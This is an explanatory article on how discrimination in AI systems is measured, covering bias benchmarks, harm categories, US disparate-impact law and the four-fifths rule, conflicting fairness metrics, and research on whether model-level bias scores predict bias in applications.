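# Measuring Discrimination and Harm in Deployed AI Systems

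## What is measured: model scores, system behaviour and harm

Fairness evaluation measures whether an AI system treats some groups worse than others and whether anyone is harmed as a result. Employers use AI to screen job applicants, lenders to judge credit, schools to score exams, and social media companies to decide which posts to remove. People who examine these systems for "bias" often measure different things. A computer scientist may mean a pattern in the numbers inside a model, while an employment lawyer usually means a gap in who got hired.

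A model's associations may not match its scores or the decisions of the company that uses it. For example, a model that associates accountants with men may still score male and female accountants alike. A company may also turn away far more women than men even when its model shows no such association.

### One hiring model at five levels

Suppose a company recruiting accountants scores résumés with a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Someone who suspects the tool favours men could look for evidence at five levels.

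The deepest level is the associations inside the model, which researchers can measure without having it do a task for anyone. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. In the Word Embedding Association Test (2017), researchers calculate how close words like "he" and "she" are to words from another domain, such as occupations. In newer models the numbers for a word change with its context, so researchers often look at word probabilities instead. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) used a test of this sort in *Bias in Language Models*. They gave the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and separately added up the probabilities of male next words ("he", "his", "boy") and female ones. If the male words total 0.06 and the female words 0.02, the male share is 0.75.

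At the next level, the evaluator gives the model an artificial test question. The WinoBias benchmark contains sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and the model has to name the person "he" refers to. The evaluator then swaps "he" for "she". A model that correctly identifies the physician more often with "he" than with "she" is relying on a stereotype, since the grammar is the same in both versions. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) also uses short questions, and Anthropic and Google both ran it on earlier models (Claude 2 and PaLM 2). Lum and colleagues point out that hardly any real user would ask a model to guess whether a generic "girl" or "boy" is better at maths.

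A simulated task is closer to how the model is actually used. The evaluator could give the model a real advert for an accounting job and a set of invented résumés, change only the names, and compare the scores, though no real applicant would lose a job as a result. Lum and colleagues had seven models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to enter some occupation, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners. They chose these tasks because parents, designers and teachers plausibly use models this way, and they call such tests RUTEd evaluations, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects".

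An evaluation can also measure the live system's decisions, which depend on more than the model. The company chooses a cut-off score and may reject everyone without a degree before the model scores anyone. Recruiters may overrule the ranking, and the applicants are only those who saw the advert. A deployed system consists of the model and the software, rules, data and people through which the model affects real cases. The surrounding choices can matter as much as the model. A small bias in the scores makes little difference if recruiters interview everyone above a low cut-off, but a large difference if they interview only the top five.

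The last level is the effect on people's lives. One rejected accountant may find an equally good job within a week while another is out of work for a year, and the company's records won't show the difference. Measuring this effect also requires a counterfactual baseline, an account of what would have happened without the system. If the recruiters who used to read the résumés favoured men more strongly than the tool does, the tool has reduced the harm even though its decisions still show a gap between men and women. The applicants don't use the tool themselves. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls people in this position indirect stakeholders, and gives the example of patients whose doctor uses a language model to take clinical notes.

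### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Researchers usually sort bias tests into two classes. An intrinsic evaluation measures bias in a model's internal representations or word probabilities, apart from any application. An extrinsic evaluation measures bias in what a system outputs or decides when performing a task. The association tests are intrinsic, while the artificial questions, the simulated tasks and the live decisions are extrinsic. Neither class measures how outputs affect people, which is the reason the outputs matter.

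An extrinsic test need not involve real-world use, and it tests a deployed system only if somebody runs it on that system. BBQ is extrinsic because answering questions is a task, yet Lum and colleagues describe it and similar benchmarks as "decontextualized from realistic use and disconnected from real harm". A vendor could report good results on a dozen extrinsic benchmarks before its product had made a decision about any applicant.

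The line between the two classes has also moved over time. Lum and colleagues trace the pair of terms to a 2020 paper by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, when "intrinsic" referred only to the geometry of the embeddings. As models changed, researchers began to count word-probability tests as intrinsic too. Some later work drew the line at fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a particular job, so even BBQ would count as intrinsic if run before fine-tuning. Lum and colleagues doubt that the line is sharp. An evaluator could have the model complete "accountant is" many thousands of times and count the male words. Their share would converge on the same probabilities that the intrinsic test extracts directly, so both procedures give the same information.

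*Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) notes that outsiders cannot inspect the internal representations of most large models, especially closed commercial ones, so they have to work from prompts and responses. An outside evaluator of the résumé tool would therefore probably have to start with the test question. This may not matter much, since an intrinsic score can be a poor guide to bias in an application.

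### Kinds of harm

A measured difference between groups is not yet a harm. Ziems and colleagues separate the harms of language models into three kinds.

Allocative harm is the unfair withholding of a resource or opportunity, such as a job, a loan or care. Ziems and colleagues cite a finding that language models can be more likely to recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects. Representational harm comes from stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group. Doan and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT recommendation letters that described the fictitious Kelly as "warm and amiable" and the fictitious Joseph as a "natural leader and role model". Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works less well for one group than for another. Models perform worse for speakers of non-standard dialects in translation, question answering and conversation, so an applicant who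 writes in such a dialect may get poorer help with a cover letter.

One harm can lead to another. Ziems and colleagues expect quality-of-service gaps to become wage gaps as models spread through workplaces, and Kelly's letter becomes an allocative problem once an employer reads it next to Joseph's. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) link intrinsic bias with representational harm and extrinsic bias with allocative harm. This link does not always hold. A test of the letters is extrinsic, because they are the output of a realistic task, but it detects representational harm.

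### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Fairness researchers have borrowed two concepts from US discrimination law. One is disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. For example, a résumé tool might give the same résumé a lower score when the name at the top is a woman's.

Disparate impact means a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of an employer that requires workers to be able to lift 100 pounds. The requirement may exclude many more women than men, and it is lawful only if business necessity justifies it. The concept is well suited to AI tools because it does not require intent. A model that is not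 given an applicant's sex can still give higher scores to résumés with features that are more common among men.

Disparate treatment and disparate impact call for different measurements. To look for disparate treatment, an evaluator can run a matched-pair test, which compares two cases that are identical except for a cue to group membership. Evidence of disparate impact comes from counting how many people in each group applied and how many were selected.

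### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The basic quantity is the selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision. Say that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to the accounting firm, and that the firm selects 60 from A and 45 from B. The selection rates are 60% and 45%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

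impact ratio for B = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

For decades, US agencies compared this ratio with a fixed threshold, known as the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted the rule as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. As the EEOC (1978) worded it, agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a gap in selection rates that is large enough and statistically reliable enough to call for scrutiny. The accounting firm's ratio of 0.75 is below this threshold.

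A selection-rate ratio below 0.8 did not by itself establish discrimination. A low ratio could be excused if the numbers were small or if a recruitment drive had made the applicant pool unusual. A ratio above 0.8 could still count against an employer if the gap was statistically and practically significant, or if the employer had discouraged a group from applying, since selection rates leave out people who never apply. An employer whose procedure had an adverse impact could also defend it by validating it, for instance with data showing that scores predict job performance. The agencies normally looked at the whole hiring process before its parts, so they would usually take no action over a résumé tool with a low ratio if later interviews evened out the final result.

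The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing adverse impact law under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, may apply to selection tools that use AI. The agency has since changed its position. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including its employee selection guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said the guidelines exposed employers to liability for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, and so pressured them to discriminate by race. On this view, a claimant must show that a specific practice caused the gap in outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection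 Guidelines* (2026).

The June opinion did not remove disparate impact from the law. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, stresses that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation, and that it binds only the EEOC. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's summary of the planned rescission left other agencies' use of the guidelines untouched. Anyone with the counts can still calculate the impact ratio.

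### Error rates, and why the measures conflict

An impact ratio does not account for which applicants were qualified. Suppose group A has 60 qualified applicants and the firm selects 48 of them, while group B has 40 and the firm selects 32.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Selected | 60 | 45 |
| **Selection rate** | **60%** | **45%** |
| Qualified | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 32 |
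| **True-positive rate** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Unqualified | 40 | 60 |
| Unqualified and selected | 12 | 13 |
| **False-positive rate** | **30%** | **22%** |

The true-positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the system selects, and the false-positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. The firm selects 80% of qualified applicants in each group, so it treats the groups equally by true-positive rate, even though the same decisions fail the four-fifths rule. Baldini and colleagues use a stricter standard called equalized odds, which compares both rates between groups and takes the larger gap. The firm misses this standard by about 8 percentage points, because it selects unqualified people more often in group A.

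More careful selection would not remove the conflict. If the firm selected every qualified applicant and nobody else, it would take 60 people from A and 40 from B, and the impact ratio would drop to 0.67. The reason is a simple identity. Write *p* for a group's base rate, here the share of its applicants who are qualified:

selection rate = *p* × true-positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate

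If both error rates are the same in two groups but *p* differs, the selection rates must also differ, unless the system's true-positive and false-positive rates are equal. Such a system is no better than a lottery at finding qualified people. The firm could reach a ratio of 0.8 by selecting three more unqualified applicants from B, which would keep the true-positive rates equal. But then a third of those selected from B would be unqualified, compared with a fifth of those from A. When base rates differ, a system cannot in general satisfy several reasonable measures of fairness at once.

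Choosing among these measures is therefore a value judgement. Someone who trusts the firm's definition of "qualified" has reason to prefer the true-positive rate, while someone who thinks the definition favours group A, or that B's lower base rate results from earlier discrimination, has reason to look at selection rates. The harm each kind of error does also depends on the task. Baldini and colleagues studied software that flags toxic comments, where a "positive" counts against the writer. A false positive removes a harmless comment and may silence a minority group, and a false negative leaves abuse in place for its targets to read.

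## The argument for judging AI systems by their effects in use

Many researchers hold that evidence of what an AI system does to people should count for more than evidence about the model inside it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Discrimination happens to people.
2. A model can discriminate only through a system that somebody uses.
3. The setting, the users and the institution change what the same model ends up doing.
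4. A test of the model alone is therefore indirect evidence. It bears on discrimination only as far as it predicts what happens in use.
5. So evidence about use should outrank evidence about the model alone.

Different researchers contributed the steps of this argument between 2019 and 2025, and no single paper contains it all in this form. Several of these researchers were criticising their own field.

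### Where the steps come from

Much research on bias has lost sight of the people who experience discrimination. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Researchers had used "racial bias" to describe both embeddings that place African American names close to unpleasant words and filters that score tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The filters affect black people's own posts, whereas the embedding result concerns text about them. Thirty of the papers gave allocative harm as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some measured a stereotype and justified the work by the stereotype's imagined effect on résumé screening. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to explain which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.

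Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, make the same point by comparing two findings. A CV filter that picks out qualified men more often than qualified women does clear harm, because qualified women lose interviews. When male names lie closer to "career" in an embedding and female names closer to "family", it is unclear what effect, if any, this has on actual women. A third of the papers they reviewed reported only intrinsic measures, such as these distances within an embedding.

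The claim that a model discriminates only through a system comes mainly from Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), who argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that ascribing it to a piece of software is a category error. One of their examples is a tool that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date. Its maker may guarantee a small racial gap at certain thresholds, but a judge decides who goes to jail and need not follow the score. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 30% of black defendants and 30% of white ones. If judges follow 80% of those recommendations for black defendants but only 50% for white ones, and detain nobody else, they jail 24% of black defendants and 15% of white ones, even though the tool recommends detention at equal rates, as its maker promised.

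The tool may also change how judges sentence. Sentencing has several purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, and Selbst and colleagues warn that a score for dangerousness can push judges towards the one purpose that is quantified. A result from one court also may not apply in another, because local concerns about fairness differ.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a testing scheme based on this dependence on context. Capability tests cover the model and its outputs, human-interaction tests cover effects on the people who use it, and systemic-impact tests cover effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, an evaluator would measure how often the system gets facts wrong, whether readers believe the errors, and whether public trust in the media suffers.

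Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, apply similar levels to fairness. Speech recognition software makes more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a court relies on the software, those errors can enter the official transcript and affect a judgment. Over many cases, they could leave a whole group with worse access to justice.

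Most testing of AI systems has measured only their capabilities. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a count from December 2023 in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context.

The remaining step, that a test of the model is only indirect evidence, concerns measurement. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrowed a method that social scientists use for things nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. The researcher states the concept, chooses observable stand-ins for it, and checks whether the resulting numbers vary as the concept should. Many US school districts have rated teachers by the change in their pupils' test scores. One respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience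 scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the scores reflected something other than good teaching.

Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity, including what happens when people act on a measurement and whether it predicts related facts that did not go into it. By the latter standard, anyone who offers an embedding score as a measure of hiring discrimination should show that it predicts something about who gets hired. Lum and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that intrinsic scores are of little use for that purpose.

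### A strong claim and a moderate one

The conclusion that evidence about use should outrank evidence about the model has a strong and a moderate version. In the strong version, only effects in use matter, so a model's bias score is irrelevant. In the moderate version, evaluators should validate every other measure against effects in use. A company may then rely on a benchmark before launch if evaluators have shown that it predicts what happens in deployment.

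Hardly anyone in this literature defends the strong claim. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) call capability tests "critical, but insufficient" and say that their layers are not in order of importance. Raman and colleagues come closer to a ranking. They want judgements of harm to be based mainly on tests with realistic data, with artificial tests as supplementary diagnostics.

Weidinger and colleagues (2025) describe how the validation could work. A model might pass its benchmarks for writing functional code, but monitoring after launch might show that users often misunderstand the code and misapply it. The developer can then use this finding to improve the benchmark for the next model by adding a test of whether people can read the code.

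The moderate claim is difficult to apply because "effects in use" can be judged by more than one standard. The accounting firm failed the four-fifths rule even though it selected the same share of qualified people from each group. A benchmark could predict one of these results but not the other. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of it. They argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are disputes about values. An evaluator therefore has to decide which idea of fairness is at stake before validating any measure.

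A measure that concerns a task can also be untrustworthy. Orgad and Belinkov used several versions of the same test data to evaluate a model that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. One of their measures, sufficiency, checks whether a prediction means the same thing for women as for men. The same model had a bias score of 1.94 on the original data, 0.74 when they balanced the sexes by repeating examples, and 9.15 when they balanced them by removing examples.

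*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement challenge, and that people with different perspectives should take part in debates over what to measure. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues built AI tools that help evaluators turn a broad concept such as fairness into an explicit, measurable account (*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, 2026). *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reports a gap between benchmark results and practical usefulness across 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law. It calls for evaluators to measure how people's own capabilities change as they keep using a system. The paper is about usefulness, but the same reasoning applies to measuring discrimination.

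### Measurement comes after the harm

One objection is that an employer who checks for discrimination only in live decisions cannot detect it until rejected applicants have already lost the jobs.

Weidinger and colleagues (2025) reply that measuring real-world performance "does not mean waiting until risks manifest". Drug developers test in stages before exposing vulnerable patients, and aircraft makers run simulations before anyone flies. Monitoring then catches what the early tests missed. After the COVID-19 vaccines were launched, for example, a US database of reported side effects helped reveal cases of heart inflammation. The finding led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

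Realistic evidence can also exist before launch. Raman and colleagues sort evaluations by when they happen and by the kind of data they use:

| | Artificial data | Real-world data |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Benchmarks, bug bounties | Tests on historical data, compliance audits |
| After deployment | Simulations, public red teaming | A/B tests, incident reports |

Bug bounties pay outsiders to find faults, red teaming means trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and A/B tests give different versions of a product to different users. The accounting firm could run its résumé tool on last year's applications before using it on new ones. The firm would learn how the tool scores real applicants, but not how recruiters would respond to the scores.

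Developers can foresee some harms without historical data. Britain's Universal Credit system calculated a claimant's monthly income over a one-month period that started when the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose benefits. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have caught this by checking whether the calculated income stayed the same when the period began on a different day.

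These replies work only for the moderate claim. A simulation run before an aircraft's first flight does not measure effects in use. Engineers trust it because earlier simulations matched how aircraft later behaved, and most AI benchmarks have no comparable record.

### A general-purpose model has too many uses

A résumé-screening tool has a single use, so its owner can count the results. A general-purpose language model may summarise medical records in one office and answer customers' complaints in another, and its developer cannot follow every use. Raman and colleagues call this difficulty a near-paradox, because fairness requires context and general-purpose AI has no set context.

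They propose dividing the work between providers and deployers. Providers, the companies that make a model available, should study how their training decisions affect later behaviour and disclose whom they supply. Deployers, the organisations that build the model into a product or use it internally, should test it on the task they know. Raman and colleagues doubt that a provider could remove bias in advance for every use. For example, a model that refuses to produce racist language may be bad at finding the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. Weidinger and colleagues (2025) add that evaluators could start with the riskiest uses, such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with the uses that affect the most vulnerable people.

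This division of labour can miss harms that build up across deployers. Suppose five employers screen the same applicants and each rejects 20%. If their decisions are unrelated, about 3 applicants in 10,000 will be rejected by all five. If they all use the same model in the same way and so reject the same people, that number rises to 2,000. Each employer's records would look the same in both cases. Raman and colleagues want providers to disclose their customers, partly so that auditors can examine rejections across employers. Without that disclosure, testing the shared model may be the only practical way to notice the problem.

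### A gap does not reveal its cause

If the accounting firm finds a gap in its selection rates, it still does not know what to change. The cause may be the job advert, the degree rule, the model or the recruiters, and replacing the model would fix only one of these. If the model is general-purpose, the cause may also lie with the company that provides it. Raman and colleagues note that the provider and the deployer can each blame the other while the harm continues.

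Evaluators can usually narrow down the cause by varying one thing at a time. The firm could rescore the same résumés under different names, or check who would have passed without the degree rule. It helps that these tests are artificial, because real applicants never differ in only one respect. Sometimes it is enough to check what a number is being used to measure. For example, researchers traced a racial gap in access to extra care to an algorithm that used health spending as a proxy for need.

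The firm needs evidence about the model to repair the system, so the objection refutes the strong claim. It is a weaker objection to the ranking, because the firm learns from the selection figures that it has a problem and, later, whether the repair worked.

However, a model may mark women down while recruiters, knowingly or not, make up the difference, so that the final figures show no gap. A gap would appear as soon as the firm cut back on recruiters. Evidence about the model is a better guide than past outcomes to what will happen when the surrounding system changes.

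### Some harms leave few records

If evaluators give priority to recorded effects, they may come to treat the easily counted harms as the only real ones. A database records that an applicant was rejected, but not that a child heard one more bedtime story in which the engineer is a man. Blodgett and colleagues insisted that representational harms are harmful in their own right, whether or not they lead to a lost job. Incident reports will not fill the gap, because people rarely report something they did not see. Raman and colleagues observe that these reports miss subtle, pervasive problems such as erasure, where a system leaves a group out altogether.

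The best reply is that reading or hearing demeaning text is itself an effect in use. Evaluators can sample a system's outputs to real users and count how often a group appears and in what roles. Raman and colleagues say that audits of historical records can detect erasure, because nobody has filtered those records for obvious harm. Experiments with volunteers can also test whether the material changes what people believe.

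Model-level tests have no special advantage here. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) describe a measure of harmful stereotyping that relied on associations between pairs of words, some of which were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". They also found 83 evaluations of representation harms in generative AI, of which 17% covered gender and occupation. Several benchmarks for discriminatory bias covered only binary gender or skin colour, and missed disability, age, religion and social class.

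This reply is only partly satisfying, because a sample of outputs shows what people saw and a short experiment shows their immediate reaction, but neither shows how years of such stories affect a child's idea of who can be an engineer. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) note that some effects are too small to detect in individual users and become visible only across a society, where many other causes are also at work.

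### Equal outcomes can hide an unjust system

Suppose a welfare agency uses software to choose claimants for fraud investigations, and the software picks equal shares of every ethnic group with equal error rates. The agency may still be harassing poor people for no good reason. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn that a statistically balanced system can support a punitive welfare policy, and that an audit can then give authority to a political choice nobody examined. They propose asking in every consequential audit who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision.

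Process also matters in law. Selbst and colleagues point out that firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the person loses the job either way. They make a similar point about the four-fifths rule, which was only the first step in a longer legal inquiry.

However, an evaluator can observe much of the process while the system is in use. They can check whether rejected people receive reasons, whether those people can reach a human with the power to change the decision, and how long a correction takes. Testing the model alone would show none of this. Supporters of the argument can therefore accept most of the objection by counting both the final decision and how people are treated as effects.

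Measuring a system's effects cannot settle whether the system should exist. Selbst and colleagues describe a "solutionism trap", in which designers improve a technology without asking whether anyone should build it. Measurements can inform that choice, for instance by showing how much fraud a benefits agency finds and how many innocent claimants it investigates, but whether the trade-off is acceptable remains a moral and political question. The argument for judging systems by their effects is about which kinds of evidence are better, and an unjust policy may remain in place even when the evidence about its outcomes is the best available.

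### Safety, and harms that cannot wait

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a parallel argument about AI safety in *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that the text of a phishing email is ordinary. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer could therefore reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners.

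Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system, so blanket statements do not help. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that models should refuse to produce it. They also say that their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. It is weakest for a model that takes many actions on its own, because the model's tendencies then affect what happens in every setting.

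How far evaluators can rely on effects in use depends largely on how often a harm occurs and whether anyone can undo it. Biased résumé scores are frequent, so an employer can count the affected decisions. It can often correct them by changing the cut-off and inviting rejected applicants back, although some will have suffered in the meantime. A rare disaster gives evaluators few cases to count, and the damage may be impossible to undo.

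Suppose a harm has probability *p* each time someone uses a system, and the uses are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each use independently has a probability *p* of causing an incident, the chance of seeing no incidents in *n* uses falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A record of *n* uses without an incident therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/*n*. A million uses without a disaster are compatible with a rate of three disasters per million, which at a billion uses a year would mean 3,000 disasters annually. The calculation also assumes that future uses will resemble past ones, which is false if a determined attacker starts using the system.

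For harms of this kind, evaluators have to rely more on tests before deployment, because testers can create the dangerous conditions on purpose instead of waiting for them. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teaming to give early warning of what attackers could do with the newest models, so that others can prepare defences. Knowledge of a model's internals also matters more here, since testers cannot try every input and may never find the one that triggers the behaviour.

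Yet the moderate claim is hard to apply in these cases. If other measures must be validated against effects in use, nobody can check whether a reassuring test result predicts safety from a catastrophe that has never happened. Evaluators have to rely on near misses, smaller failures and an understanding of how the model works. The comparison with drugs and aircraft may also mislead, because those industries learned from many accidents that were terrible but limited. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) complained that many proposals for regulating advanced AI ignore "the technical and strategic realities of safely creating powerful AI".

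Phishing is a safety problem common enough to count, while some discrimination is irreversible, so the line between harms that can be measured in use and harms that call for earlier testing does not fall neatly between safety and fairness. If a hospital's system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies, better figures the following year will not help that patient, so the hospital has good reason to test the system on past cases before it affects anyone's care.

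## Whether model-level bias scores predict bias in applications

Since 2020, several groups have tested whether a bias score taken from a model predicts how biased the finished application will be, and their results conflict. If it does, an employer or hospital could save a lot of work when testing a system before using it. Many researchers had assumed for years that it does. They measured stereotypes in a model, altered the model until the score improved, and expected fairer applications to follow.

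### How researchers test the link

Researchers give an intrinsic bias score to each of many models, or to many versions of one model. They then have each model perform a task, such as detecting hate speech, and measure how much worse it does for one group than for another. Finally, they calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores, usually as Pearson's *r*. If *r* is 1, the scores rise together in a straight line, and the intrinsic score predicts bias in the task perfectly. If *r* is 0, the scores have no linear relationship. If *r* is negative, models that score as more biased on the intrinsic test tend to be less biased in the task.

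The first large experiment of this kind used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Its inventors modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people associate, for example, men with careers. WEAT works as follows:

1. Choose two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*. These could be jobs stereotyped as male ("carpenter", "physician") and jobs stereotyped as female ("nurse", "secretary").
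2. Choose two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as male words ("he", "him") and female words ("she", "her").
3. For each target word *w*, calculate the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of every attribute word. The cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Then subtract the average similarity to the female words from the average similarity to the male words:

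s(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

4. Compare the two sets of jobs, and divide by the standard deviation of s across all the target words:

effect size = (mean of s over *X* − mean of s over *Y*) / standard deviation of s over *X* and *Y* together

Suppose s is 0.15 for "carpenter", 0.05 for "physician", −0.20 for "nurse" and −0.10 for "secretary". The male jobs average 0.10 and the female jobs −0.15, a difference of 0.25. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.16, gives an effect size of about 1.6. Because of the division, the effect size depends on how cleanly the two sets of jobs separate, not on how far apart they are. If all four scores were a tenth as large, it would still be about 1.6.

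### Early experiments found no reliable link

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared WEAT with task bias across hundreds of trained models. To get a wide range of bias levels, they made some embeddings less biased and others more biased. They did this in some cases by changing the training text, for instance removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" to weaken a stereotype. In others, they adjusted finished embeddings by moving pairs of words such as "she" and "housekeeper" further apart or closer together. They then used the embeddings in hate speech detectors in English and Spanish, and in English software for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a word like "he" refers to.

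No pattern held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. The clearest link was in coreference resolution, where WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with task bias for word2vec, a common method of making embeddings. It had no significant correlation for fastText, another common method, which builds each word's embedding from fragments of the word. In English hate speech detection, the results depended on how the researchers had altered the embeddings. For recall, the share of hateful tweets that a detector catches, one type of alteration gave a moderate positive correlation and the other a moderate negative one, so the combined data showed no correlation.

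Even with unaltered embeddings, the choice of embedding method could reverse the direction of bias. Hate speech detectors built on fastText were 10 percentage points more precise for speech aimed at men than for speech aimed at women, while those built on word2vec were 4 points less precise for speech aimed at men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised engineers to test the application directly for bias.

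Newer language models gave researchers more intrinsic measures, but Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, found that many of these are incompatible with one another. Some measures use the probabilities a model assigns to a missing word. When the first word of "He is a doctor" is deleted, for example, BERT gives "He" a probability of 0.615. These scores depend heavily on the wording of the sentence and the choice of gendered words. Embedding-based scores also depend on which of the model's internal numbers the researcher treats as the embedding. If two measures rank the same models differently by bias, they cannot both predict bias in the same application.

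In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues tested 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They used two intrinsic (model-level) measures, one based on embeddings and one on word probabilities, and four measures of toxicity or sentiment in tasks. For each measure, they calculated how much a model's scores varied between groups defined by gender, race or religion. They then correlated each intrinsic measure with each task measure across the models, separately for gender, race and religion. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative.

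In the same year, Steed and colleagues named the assumption behind this research the bias transfer hypothesis. It holds that social biases a model learns in pre-training, its first and longest round of training, reappear as harmful behaviour once someone adapts the model to a task. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work, including that of Steed and colleagues, as largely finding that the hypothesis does not hold for fine-tuned BERT-like models.

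### Evidence that bias can carry over

In other experiments, biases or corrections of biases have lasted through further training. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) studied hate speech detectors, which often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". They trained a detector on half of a collection of social media posts and penalised it for relying on words that name groups. They then replaced its final layer and trained it on the other half without the penalty.

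On test sentences made from templates, the gap in false positives between groups was 10.0, compared with 17.7 for a detector trained in both rounds without the penalty. On real posts from the collection, the gap was only slightly smaller, at 34.3 compared with 37.4. A detector trained only on the second half, with the penalty, had much smaller gaps on both tests (4.8 and 18.7). The correction therefore carried over, but it reduced the gap less than correcting the final model directly. Jin and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to new datasets and tasks.

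In *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman and colleagues similarly found that a bias from pre-training could survive fine-tuning in image models, even when they had explicitly debiased the fine-tuning data.

These two experiments do not show that an intrinsic score predicts bias in an application. Jin and colleagues, for example, reduced bias by changing how a model performed a task, and did not try to improve its score on a test like WEAT. But if biases can survive fine-tuning, an intrinsic score that fails to predict them may be measuring the wrong thing.

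A model-level bias score may fail to predict bias in an application because the two tests measure different stereotypes. Some of the WEAT word lists that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used test whether maths is closer to male words than the arts are, while their coreference test concerns jobs such as physician and secretary. A model could have one stereotype without the other. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with word lists taken from the task data. For coreference, they used the stereotyped jobs in the test sentences. For hate speech, they used words typical of hateful tweets and words typical of each group. They found moderate to high correlations with some measures of task bias, but little or no correlation with others.

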